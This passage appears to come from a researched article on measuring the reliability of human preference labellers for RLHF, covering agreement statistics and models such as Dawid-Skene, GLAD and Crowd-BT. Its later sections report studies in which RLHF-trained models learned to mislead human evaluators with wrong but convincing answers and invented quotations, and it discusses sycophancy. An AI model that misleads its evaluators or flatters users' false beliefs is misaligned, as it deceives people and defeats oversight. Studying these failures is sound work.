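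*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports a different result for aesthetic judgements, where annotators agreed more when they compared pairs than when they gave ratings. Individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. Annotators used the rating scale very differently, with average scores from 2.30 to 3.65, and comparisons remove that difference. But annotators still differed in how readily they called ties. Some never did, one did so in about a quarter of cases, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus.

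High agreement within a group does not guarantee agreement with another group. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref items on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The groups gave different answers on 23.6% of these items and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. An expert scored against crowdworkers would lose points on such items even though the other expert had given the same answer.

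### The ceiling on agreement

Careful people don't always agree, so there is a limit to how well a careful labeller can score. Let p be the share of careful people who prefer the more popular answer. If an employer picks two of them at random, both will choose the popular answer with probability p², and both will choose the other with probability (1 − p)². Therefore

chance that two careful people agree = p² + (1 − p)²

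With positions shuffled, the corresponding kappa is (2p − 1)².

| How careful people split | Two of them agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 0 |
| 60/40 | 52% | 0.04 |
| 70/30 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 80/20 | 68% | 0.36 |
| 90/10 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 95/5 | 90.5% | 0.81 |

Even if nine in ten careful people prefer the same answer on every item, two people chosen at random will disagree almost one time in five. Social scientists who classify texts often want an alpha of at least 0.8 and reject data below 0.667. An employer who followed that rule would throw out preference data from labellers who split 90/10 on every item, even though they did nothing wrong. The rule makes more sense for classification, where written instructions can usually settle the answer.

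Even Stiennon and colleagues' own researchers agreed with one another only about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. On comparisons they had discussed, agreement was about 95%, which suggests that some of the disagreement was not a fixed difference in taste. One researcher may have pointed out an error that another had missed, or simply persuaded the other to change their answer. The annotators in *Reward Lightning* also discussed their conflicting judgements on 200 pilot pairs before the main work, and then reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 on a sample of 1,000. An employer can't expect the same level of agreement from labellers who have never discussed an item.

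An average agreement rate doesn't show why people disagreed. Labellers would agree about 73% of the time if careful people split 84/16 on every item, if 46% of items had an obvious winner and the rest were toss-ups, or if every item had an obvious winner and each labeller guessed on 32% of them. Collecting a third label for each item doesn't distinguish these cases. With two options, the pairwise rate determines the share of items on which all three labellers agree, which is about 60% in each case.

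The limit for models trained on Lv and colleagues' labels is probably well above the 71.4% that they call a practical upper bound. Two people can disagree because either of them has an unusual view, whereas a model that always picks the popular answer disagrees only with people whose view is unusual. On items with an 80/20 split, two people agree 68% of the time, but the model would match one person 80% of the time and the majority of three people 90% of the time. Lv and colleagues tested their models against majority votes, which raises the limit further. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, people agreed with one another only 56% of the time, yet a language model matched their majority 72% of the time. A labeller whose judgement is unusually close to what most people prefer can also agree with his peers more often than two labellers typically agree with each other.

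### How many items a score needs

A score from a limited number of items also contains luck. If a labeller has probability m of matching on each of n independent items, the standard error of his score is

√(m × (1 − m) / n)

About two scores in three will fall within one standard error of the true rate, and about 95% will fall within two.

On items with a 60/40 split, an honest labeller matches the answer most careful people would choose 60% of the time, and a coin-flipper matches it 50% of the time. After 100 items, the standard error of each labeller's match rate is about five points, so the ten-point gap is only about two standard errors. Even if the employer knew the majority answer to every item, a pass threshold of 55% would wrongly fail about 15% of honest labellers and pass about 15% of coin-flippers. He would need about 400 items to bring both errors down to 2% or 3%.

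An employer needs far fewer items to detect guessing when the items are clearer. On items where people split 90/10, an honest labeller matches 90% of the time, and with a threshold of 75% both error rates are around 1% after 25 items. Most of the power to detect guessing therefore comes from items on which people largely agree, and an employer who wants to find careless labellers quickly should use those.

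These figures are optimistic because an employer usually has a few peers to compare a labeller with, not the whole population. On a 60/40 split, the majority of three careful peers picks the less popular answer 35% of the time. An honest labeller then matches the majority on only 53% of items, and it takes about 1,100 items to separate his score from a coin-flipper's by two standard errors. With a single peer, he matches on 52% of items, and the same separation takes about 2,500 items. Adding peers improves the consensus but does not remove the need for more items. A labeller whose 100 answers are each compared with those of four peers has still made only 100 choices, so treating the 400 comparisons as independent makes his score look more precise than it is.

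A labeller who reads most items and guesses on the rest is even harder to catch. As calculated earlier, someone who guesses on one item in five scores only two points below a fully careful labeller on a 60/40 split and eight points below on a 90/10 split. Even the eight-point gap is only about two standard errors after 100 items.

Ranking labellers makes the problem worse, because someone always comes last. Suppose 200 equally careful labellers each judge 100 items and have a 73% chance of agreeing with their peers on each. By luck alone, the lowest score will typically be about 61% and the highest about 85%. An employer who dismissed the bottom ten would be choosing them at random, and the remaining labellers' scores would probably fall back towards 73% in the next batch.

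### Labellers who judge different items

Scoring labellers on more items reduces the effect of luck, but it does not correct for some labellers getting harder items than others. Suppose 80% of the items some labellers get are split 90/10 and 20% are split 60/40, while other labellers get those proportions reversed. Their expected scores against the population majority are as follows.

| Labeller | Mostly clear items | Mostly close calls |
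|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 84% | 66% |
| Guesses on one item in five | 77% | 63% |
| Guesses on half the items | 67% | 58% |
| Always guesses | 50% | 50% |

A labeller who guesses on half the items in a set of mostly clear comparisons will score slightly higher than a careful labeller who gets mostly close calls. Giving each of them 10,000 items would only make the employer more confident in the wrong ranking. Kappa doesn't change the ranking either, because it only rescales the raw agreement score when positions are shuffled.

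Such differences occur in real projects. Lv and colleagues found a kappa of 0.50 for reports on law and regulation and 0.35 for reports on the arts. If chance agreement is about 50%, raw agreement is about 75% for law and 67% for the arts, so an expert who mostly judges arts reports would score about eight points lower than one who mostly judges law reports. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, kappa was 0.78 for one of the easier pairings of models, against 0.52 overall. People are also less likely to repeat their own judgements when the choice is close. In the small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same answer again 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59% of the time if they had called it slightly better.

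The simplest solution is to assign items at random, so that every labeller gets the same mix on average. If specialists have to work on different subjects, the employer can compare each one only with others in the same subject, or score everyone on a shared set of items. The employer can also adjust for each item by comparing the labeller's agreement with the rate at which the other labellers agreed with one another on it. A score of 66% is no cause for concern if the others averaged 65% on the same items.

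Jha found no sign in MultiPref that difficulty can be predicted in advance from how evenly matched two models are. Expert and crowd majorities differed on 48% of items when the models were closest in overall quality and on 51% when they were furthest apart. A generally better model can still write the worse answer to a particular prompt.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the pairs of answers people disagreed on most were mostly different when they scored each answer separately and when they compared the two. The overlap was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that difficulty depends more on the format of the task than on the item. That may be too strong, because with two people per item, a large disagreement can easily be an accident of who labelled it. For the same reason, an employer who estimates difficulty from two or three labels per item will often mistake one careless label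 for a sign that the item is hard.

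## Statistical models that weigh labellers by estimated reliability

A majority vote counts every labeller equally, so in the ten-item example Eva's coin flips counted as much as the choices of each of the four people who read the answers. An employer who knew how reliable each labeller was could give the better ones more weight. But measuring reliability requires the right answers, and the employer needs to know who is reliable to work those out. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both together. They wrote about patient records, where observers make errors and the true value may be unavailable.

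### The Dawid-Skene model step by step

The model treats the right answer to each item as unknown. Each labeller has a confusion matrix, a table showing how often they give each answer when a particular answer is right. With two options, two numbers determine the whole table: how often the labeller chooses A when A is better, and how often they choose B when B is better.

The calculation starts with a rough guess at the answers, uses it to estimate the error tables, uses those to improve the guess, and repeats. This is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) uses the share of votes as the first guess. In the ten-item example, three of the five labellers chose A on item 5, so the probability that A is better starts at 60%. Over all ten items, these probabilities add up to 5.2, so A is better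 on an estimated 5.2 items and B on 4.8.

The next step is to estimate each labeller's error table. Ana chose A on items 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, where the probabilities that A is better are 0.8, 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6. These add up to 4.4, so she chose A on an estimated 4.4 of the 5.2 items where A is better, or 85%. The same calculation for each labeller gives the first two columns of figures below.

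| Labeller | Round 1: chooses A when A is better | Round 1: chooses B when B is better | Round 2: chooses A when A is better | Round 2: chooses B when B is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 85% | 67% | 96% | 80% |
| Ben | 69% | 71% | 69% | 71% |
| Cleo | 73% | 75% | 85% | 88% |
| Dan | 65% | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Eva | 54% | 54% | 45% | 45% |

With these tables, the employer can go back to the answers. On item 6, Ana, Ben and Eva chose A, while Cleo and Dan chose B. The probability of exactly those five choices, with the labellers in alphabetical order, is

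if A is better: 0.846 × 0.692 × 0.269 × 0.346 × 0.538 = 0.029

if B is better: 0.333 × 0.292 × 0.750 × 0.667 × 0.458 = 0.022

Cleo's figure in the first line, 0.269, is the chance that she picks B when A is better. The last step of the round multiplies the two results by the overall shares of A and B (0.52 and 0.48), then divides the product for A by the sum of both products. This gives a 59% probability that A is better.

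Item 5 also had a three-to-two vote for A, but the probability of A rises from 60% to 85% because Ana, Cleo and Dan chose A and Eva chose B. In the second round, Eva's figures fall to 45%, close to what a coin-flipper should get, and the probability of A for item 6 drops to 39%. B is now the more likely answer for item 6, even though Eva's coin flip had given A the majority.

Each round makes the observed answers at least as probable as before, so the estimates settle, though not always on the best solution. Ten items are too few for this to work well. If the employer keeps running rounds, the estimated answers come to match Cleo's on all ten items, and her error table shows no errors. Her high weight makes her answers count as the truth, which raises her weight further. A labeller's own vote therefore still contributes to his score, as it does in a majority score that fails to exclude it,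 and it contributes most for labellers with the highest weights.

### How much each vote counts

If a labeller is right with probability r whichever answer is better, his vote has a weight of

ln(r / (1 − r))

This is the log-odds that he is right. The employer adds the weights of everyone who chose A and subtracts the weights of everyone who chose B. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the labellers' choices were counted, a positive total favours A.

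A labeller who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five of the 60% labellers add up to 2.03, so if all five choose A and the 90% labeller chooses B, the total favours B, but only with a probability of 54%. A sixth 60% labeller choosing A would reverse the result. A labeller who is right half the time has a weight of zero.

When a labeller is highly reliable, a small error in his estimated reliability can change his weight considerably. After 100 items, even when the correct answers are known, the standard error for a labeller who is right 90% of the time is three percentage points. His weight is 1.90 if his true rate is 87% and 2.59 if it is 93%. At 98%, it would be 3.89, enough to outvote nine labellers who are each right 60% of the time. An employer who overestimates a few people's reliability can end up with a dataset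 that mostly reflects those people's judgement.

### Telling bias from random answering

A labeller's error table can show a consistent bias that an overall agreement rate hides. Suppose a labeller who favours the first answer shown chooses it 95% of the time when it is better, but chooses the second only 65% of the time when that one is better. With positions shuffled, he is right on 80% of items. His vote for a first answer has a weight of only 1.00, because he also chooses the first answer 35% of the time when it is worse. His vote for a second answer has a weight of 2.56, because he chooses the second only 5% of the time when it is worse. A labeller who picks the first answer 65% of the time without reading anything has a weight of zero for both votes.

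Raykar and Yu turned this distinction into a score. If a is the rate at which a labeller picks the first answer when it is better, and b is the same rate for the second answer, then

spammer score = (a + b − 1)²

A score near zero indicates a spammer, someone whose answers don't depend on the item, while a perfect labeller scores 1.

| Labeller | a | b | Right, positions shuffled | Spammer score |
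|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.64 |
| Leans towards the first answer | 95% | 65% | 80% | 0.36 |
| Always picks the first answer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reads the scale backwards | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.64 |

The score does not depend on how common each answer is. The three-option version would give a score of zero to a worker in the Brexit project who always chose "neither", even though that worker would have passed the majority threshold.

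Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang's *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2010) also judged workers by their error tables. As Raykar and Yu describe the method, it converts each label into probabilities for the true answer. After this correction, a biased worker's label still clearly favours one answer, while a spammer's labels all produce the same uninformative probabilities. Raykar and Yu's own algorithm removes spammers, re-estimates the answers from the remaining labellers, and repeats. They report that it was at least as accurate as earlier methods while relying on far fewer labellers.

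The last row of the table needs caution. The arithmetic reverses the votes of a labeller who is usually wrong, which is right if he has mixed up the two ends of the scale. But in preference data, a labeller may disagree with the others because he likes short answers and they like long ones. Reversing his votes would then count his honest preference for short answers as a preference for long ones.

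### Guessing and difficult items

An error table has many entries to estimate when there are several possible answers. Hovy and colleagues proposed MACE in 2013, which uses a simpler model of labeller error. According to *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018), MACE assumes that on each item a labeller either gives the right answer or ignores the item and picks from his own habitual mix of answers. The employer gets an estimate of how often each labeller tries and which answers he tends to give when he isn't trying.

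Dawid-Skene and MACE both assume that a labeller is equally reliable on every item. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), a paper about labelling images. In their model, GLAD, the probability that a labeller is right is

1 / (1 + exp(−ability × ease))

In GLAD, a labeller with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, and a labeller with an ability of 0.5 is right 62% of the time. On a harder item with an ease of 0.2, they are right 60% and 52% of the time, so the gap shrinks from 26 points to 7. A mistake on a hard item therefore lowers a labeller's estimated ability only slightly. This makes it fairer to compare labellers who had mostly clear items with those who had mostly close calls, provided each item has enough labels to estimate how hard it is. GLAD also allows negative ability for labellers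 who are systematically wrong.

### Comparing the models with a majority vote

Paun and colleagues tested six models, including Dawid-Skene and MACE but not GLAD itself, on four language datasets with answer keys. The largest came from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players mark what phrases in a text refer to. Majority voting recovered 88% of the answers there, MACE 93% and Dawid-Skene 94%. On a set of 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, majority voting got 90%, MACE 93% and Dawid-Skene 92%. On the other two datasets, the models gained nothing or almost nothing, because majority voting already got 94% and 99%.

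The models did better at scoring people. On Phrase Detectives, the correlation between players' estimated and true accuracy was 0.77 with scoring against the majority and 0.88 with Dawid-Skene. For 19 players known to be good, it rose from 0.65 to 0.99. Peer agreement was therefore less informative about these good players, the kind an employer would most want to keep, than about players overall.

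Seven players had confessed to spamming. They almost always chose the most common category, which gave them a median accuracy of 55%, and the best of them reached about 74%. In the error table, a typical spammer gave the same answer at least 92% of the time, whatever the correct category was, and MACE gave that player a credibility of zero. A typical good player had high accuracy throughout, except for mistaking one category for another 21% of the time. An employer could fix that error with one correction to the player's instructions.

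More complicated models did not always do better. A version of Dawid-Skene that pulls each labeller's estimates towards the group average usually helps when people have labelled few items, but it got only 89% on Phrase Detectives. This was probably because the players formed two groups, a few excellent and many poor, and the average described neither. Paun and colleagues could not fit the models with item difficulty to that dataset because half the players had labelled 13 items or fewer. Preference data is often just as sparse. All four datasets had right answers, so the results don't show how well the models work when people are stating preferences.

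### Joining reliability to pairwise choices

Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013, adds labeller reliability to the Bradley-Terry formula that developers use for reward models. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes it as giving each worker a parameter between 0 and 1. If P is the Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer A to B, and r is the labeller's parameter, then

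P(labeller chooses A) = r × P + (1 − r) × (1 − P)

With rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, P is 73%. A labeller with r = 0.9 then chooses A 68% of the time, one with r = 0.5 chooses it half the time, and one with r = 0.1 chooses it 32% of the time. Even a labeller with r = 1 picks the less popular answer 27% of the time, so an unpopular choice lowers his estimated reliability only slightly when the two answers have similar rewards.

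Crowd-BT estimates a score for every item as well as a parameter for every labeller, so each item needs to appear in many comparisons. Chen and colleagues handled sparse data by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item. The method suits ranking a few dozen AI models from thousands of votes. But in training data, an answer may appear in only one pair, so no other comparison helps estimate its score. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) still uses Crowd-BT as a baseline.

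Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, replaced Crowd-BT's reliability parameter with the share of comparisons on which a labeller makes a real choice rather than a random one. They resampled the labellers in several datasets and checked how often each method ranked the same AI model first as a reference ranking did. HUMAINE and MT-Bench contain judgements of language models, and the last two rows come from a study of image compression.

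| Data | Bradley-Terry, all labellers equal | Crowd-BT | Aczel and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| MT-Bench | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images, screened labellers | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Images, unscreened labellers | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |

Modelling reliability helped most when some labellers were bad and hardly at all when they were uniformly good. On HUMAINE, Crowd-BT did much worse than treating all labellers as equally reliable, so a poor estimate of reliability can be worse than none. The image data had fewer than 40 comparisons per person, which the researchers suspect was too few for Crowd-BT. The paper discloses that two of its three authors worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of analysis and paid for the image study.

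They also found that the model assigned higher estimates of quality to labellers who agreed more with the final ranking, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.72, and took this as evidence that it identifies reliable people. But the ranking came from the labellers' own choices, so the quality estimate is largely a refined measure of agreement.

### Uses on preference data

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid-Skene to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They allowed three true answers (first, second or tie), so each labeller had a three-by-three error table. They averaged the three rates of correct answers in each table to get a reliability score. Guessing gives a score of 0.33, and a labeller who never calls a tie can't score above 0.67, even if they always find the better answer when there is one. The average score on MultiPref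 was 0.65, and the researchers traced most scores below 0.4 to people who had labelled very few items.

The model classified more items as ties than a simple vote did, 29% instead of 12% on MultiPref and 32% instead of 12% on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues left the ties out of training and gave less weight to items on which reliable labellers disagreed. A Llama model trained on the MultiPref data with DPO then won 46.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user questions, up from 43.7%. A Qwen model's win rate fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. Dropping the comparisons labellers felt least confident about, which requires no reliability estimates, raised the Llama model's win rate to 45.2%, about half the gain.

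Better training results don't show that the people with low scores were worse labellers. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its labellers, so the researchers treated each rating's position in the record as if it were a person. The six resulting "labellers" scored between 0.48 and 0.70, but each position probably contains ratings from many people.

Huang and colleagues also say their scores don't unfairly penalise labellers who were given many ambiguous items, because the method estimates answers and reliability together. This is doubtful, since Dawid-Skene has no term for difficulty. If the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being the better one, a labeller's choice counts as half right and half wrong whichever they pick. Enough such items will pull a careful labeller's score towards 50%.

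If an item has only one label, there are no peers' labels to compare it with. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model's prediction instead. During training, it calculates the probability that each label is correct from the labeller's estimated reliability and the current model's prediction. Suppose the model gives a 20% chance to the answer the labeller chose. If his reliability is 90%, the label has a 69% chance of being correct, and if it is 60%, the chance is 27%. Training moves the model's prediction towards this probability, whereas ordinary DPO would push it towards 100%. The labeller's new reliability estimate is the average of these probabilities over all his labels.

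Cao and colleagues report gains of up to 7.0 percentage points in win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation. They also prove that the method recovers each labeller's true reliability, but the proof assumes that the model's predictions already match people's true preferences exactly. In practice the model has learned from the other labellers, so agreement with the model is indirectly agreement with peers. If most labellers make the same error, the model can learn it and lower the estimated reliability of anyone who avoids it.

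Most of these methods also give each labeller a single score for all subjects. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out this limitation. A programmer may be an excellent judge of code but a poor judge of medical advice, and a single score will understate his reliability on code and overstate it on medical advice.

### If there is no single right answer

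All these models assume an underlying truth, either a right answer for each item or a common scale of quality. Ghafouri and colleagues identify the same assumption in RLHF generally, where combining the answers of labellers who disagree is supposed to recover a true signal. Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a statistical summary and need not be objectively correct, though the arithmetic is the same either way.

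Suppose 100 careful people label each item and split 60/40 every time. Dawid-Skene will estimate that each person is right 60% of the time. On an item with 60 votes for A and 40 for B, the 20 extra votes have a total weight of 8.1 in log-odds, which makes the probability that A is better 99.97%. The model therefore treats the 40 people who chose B as mistaken. If the same 40 people are in the minority every time, their estimated accuracy falls towards zero, and the model counts their votes as evidence for the opposite answer. Some models avoid this by representing several viewpoints separately, but standard Dawid-Skene does not.

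### If labellers make the same mistakes

When the calculation multiplied five probabilities together for item 6, it assumed that labellers err independently once the right answer is given. Statisticians call this conditional independence. It lets the model work without an answer key, as a simple case with three labellers shows. If each has the same accuracy on both answers, and c is twice the agreement rate of a pair minus 1, then for labellers 1, 2 and 3

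(2 × accuracy of labeller 1 − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

Say Fay is right 90% of the time, Gus 80% and Hal 70%. If their errors are independent, Fay and Gus agree on 74% of items, Fay and Hal on 66%, and Gus and Hal on 62%. The values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For Fay, the formula gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so the employer can work out from the agreement rates alone that her accuracy is 90%.

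Now suppose Gus and Hal both tend to pick the longer answer, so that Hal makes every mistake Gus makes, plus some of his own. Their accuracies are still 80% and 70%, and each agrees with Fay as often as before, but they now agree with each other on 90% of items. The formula gives Gus an impossible accuracy of more than 100%. The best available fit puts Gus at 100%, Hal at 90% and Fay at 74%. Fay, the best labeller, comes last because the model counts the agreement caused by Gus and Hal's shared habit as evidence of their accuracy.

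### If the majority is wrong

The square root in the formula can also be negative, which would make Fay right 10% of the time. Swapping every right answer for its opposite, and every labeller's accuracy for their error rate, leaves the observed labels equally probable. The models include the assumption that most labellers are better than chance, which rules out this second solution. Starting the calculation from the majority vote builds in that assumption.

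*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) analyses the problem for AI systems that learn simulated control tasks from human-style comparisons. Its method gives each source of comparisons a positive, zero or negative trust value. All sources start with equal influence, so the larger group sets the direction of the reward, and the method then learns to distrust the smaller group. When most sources were reliable, the method chose the right direction in about 99% of artificial tests. If most sources were reversed, the system would learn the opposite of the intended behaviour. Paun and colleagues addressed the mirror-image problem with a few items whose answers were known, such as five per category.

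A few known answers are enough to rule out a complete reversal, but they may miss an error that affects only some items. Suppose ten people label 100 comparisons. They all agree on 80, and on the other 20, nine choose the longer answer and the tenth chooses the shorter one. The labels would be the same whether the longer answers were better or just padded. In the first case, nine labellers are perfect and the tenth is right 80% of the time. In the second, the tenth is perfect and the other nine are right 80% of the time.

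When nine labellers agree and a tenth disagrees, Dawid-Skene will assign a probability close to 1 to the tenth being at fault. If nine people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the chance that all nine are wrong on a given item is about one in two million. That figure comes from the assumption of independence, not from the labels. If all nine prefer longer responses, they will tend to be wrong on the same items. Hiring ten more people with the same preference would push the estimated probability that the tenth labeller was at fault even higher.

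## When the majority is wrong and the careful labeller scores lower

Suppose an employer gives a group of labellers 100 comparisons. On 80 of them, the better answer is easy to recognise. On the other 20, one answer is well written but contains an error that takes effort to find, such as an invented statistic, while the other is plainer but correct. Paul, a typical member of the group, picks the better answer on 90% of the easy comparisons but only 20% of the hidden-error ones. Nora checks facts before she chooses, and picks the better answer on 95% of the easy comparisons and 90% of the hidden-error ones.

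If nearly everyone else labels the way Paul does, the majority of a large group will be right on almost every plain item and wrong on almost every hidden-error item.

| | Paul | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 plain items | 72 | 76 |
| Right on the 20 hidden-error items | 4 | 18 |
| **Right in total** | **76** | **94** |
| Matches the majority on plain items | 72 | 76 |
| Matches the majority on hidden-error items | 16 | 2 |
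| **Peer-agreement score** | **88** | **78** |

Nora gets 18 more answers right than Paul, but her agreement score is ten points lower. An employer who stopped giving work to anyone scoring below 80% would drop Nora but keep Paul.

If h is the share of hidden-error items, then

Paul's score = 0.90 × (1 − h) + 0.80 × h

Nora's score = 0.95 × (1 − h) + 0.10 × h

Nora and Paul score the same when h is 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. Nora scores higher when h is below that, as she should. Paul scores higher when h is above it, and having them label more items doesn't change this.

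Other ways of computing the score change this result very little. If the employer compares Paul and Nora with the majority of three typical peers, who don't always vote alike, Paul scores 85% and Nora 78%, and the ranking reverses when about 8% of items have hidden errors. With pairwise scoring, Paul scores 79% and Nora 74%, and the ranking reverses at about 9%.

### Why hiring more labellers doesn't help

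An employer who distrusts a small majority may pay more people to label each item. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows when this helps. It assumes that a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct, that each voter has the same chance of being right, and that the voters' mistakes are independent. If that chance is above 50%, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and a large enough group is almost certain to be right. If it is below 50%, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, so it is best to use a single voter.

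Both halves of the theorem apply to the example, because each typical labeller is right 90% of the time on plain items and 20% of the time on hidden-error items.

| Typical labellers voting | Majority right on plain items | Majority right on hidden-error items | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| 3 | 97% | 10% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 6% | 80% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 2% | 80% |

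Typical labellers are right 76% of the time, and a majority of nine is right on 80% of items. The majority would be right on 96% if the labellers' mistakes were independent, but it does less well because the mistakes fall on the same items.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who study the theorem as an argument for democracy, call the assumption of independent voters "notoriously violated" and blame it for the conclusion that large crowds are infallible. They prove a different theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. The last column of the table roughly fits this pattern, with a gain of four points from one labeller to three and no gain from three to nine.

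They also argue that deliberation and education, which seem unnecessary in Condorcet's version, matter again in theirs. For labellers, education would mean training in how to find hidden errors. If training raised the typical labeller's accuracy on those items from 20% to 60%, a majority of nine would be right on 73% of them instead of 2%. Adding labellers would then help, and so would comparing each labeller's answers with those of the others.

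### Confident wording and convincing mistakes

The example depends on typical labellers missing the same errors. Two older studies compared people's verdicts with a more careful check and found that people do tend to miss the same ones.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several language models to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked each answer for several types of error and were instructed to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers combined different workers' marks for each answer, usually by taking the most common one. They also checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

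| How the model had to write | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Answers with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| With authority | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the wording became more confident, the researchers found more errors and the crowd found fewer. The crowd's figures already combine several people's marks, so adding another typical worker would probably have changed them little. The researchers concede that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, but bias alone seems unlikely to explain why the gap grew with the confidence of the text.

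These workers weren't clicking at random. In an earlier round of the same project, Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that belonged to a different prompt, and workers rated them lower more than 97% of the time. The workers also agreed fairly well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on AC1, a chance-corrected measure that, unlike kappa, can stay high when almost everyone gives the same answer. But workers also count as agreeing when they all overlook the same error.

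Lack of time may explain much of this. Workers received 60 pence for checking two answers against the whole list of error types, and median earnings of over £13 an hour imply that they spent less than three minutes on each pair.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used tasks with known answers. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people whether the models' answers were correct. The 35 people judging the reading task had three minutes per answer, and the ten students judging programs had ten minutes. All earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers measured how often people accepted wrong answers from the models before and after RLHF.

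| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. People spent about the same time or slightly longer on each answer, yet 71% to 90% of them, depending on the task, made more mistakes. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations full of economic figures, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree.

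In both reading tasks, the acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from below 50% to above it. Above 50%, Condorcet's theorem implies that a majority is more likely to err than an individual. If every wrong answer were equally convincing, the figures in the first row imply that a majority of five people would have accepted 33% of them before training and 77% after it. Some wrong answers are more convincing than others, so the real change would probably be smaller.

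The programming task also shows how people come to share a mistake. In a pilot, evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests and avoided complicated inputs. After RLHF, the model could produce wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only at 0.49 with whether the program worked. Someone who tried a harder input would have been right and in the minority. Wen and colleagues had built this weakness into the training by rewarding programs for passing the two simplest tests. When they rewarded complete correctness instead, the model misled people far less often.

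Developers often train a model on one round of comparisons, then collect the next round from that model's outputs. The results suggest that hidden-error items could become a larger share of the work with each round. Nora might then have a higher peer score than Paul at the start of a project and a lower one by the end, even though neither had changed how they worked.

Task design can also push everyone towards the same mistake. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels suggested by an AI system. When they had to correct every label they marked as wrong, they made fewer corrections and missed more errors. Extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Requiring a written explanation only from labellers who reject the usual answer may have the same effect.

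### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Labellers may encourage it by choosing agreeable answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite a 2024 paper by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, after allowing for its truthfulness and other qualities. They suggest two reasons. An agreeable answer can feel more supportive, even to a labeller who doesn't share the user's belief. Or the labeller does share it, and so will agree with the wrong answer and with any peer who holds the same misconception.

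A newer measurement suggests that the preference is weaker than this account implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them researchers at Meta, used a language model to grade how strongly each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. The model's grades matched people's verdicts on about 92% of test items. They applied it to three sets of preference data: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, labelled by crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on answers from two models; and Community Alignment, labelled by people in five countries.

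| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

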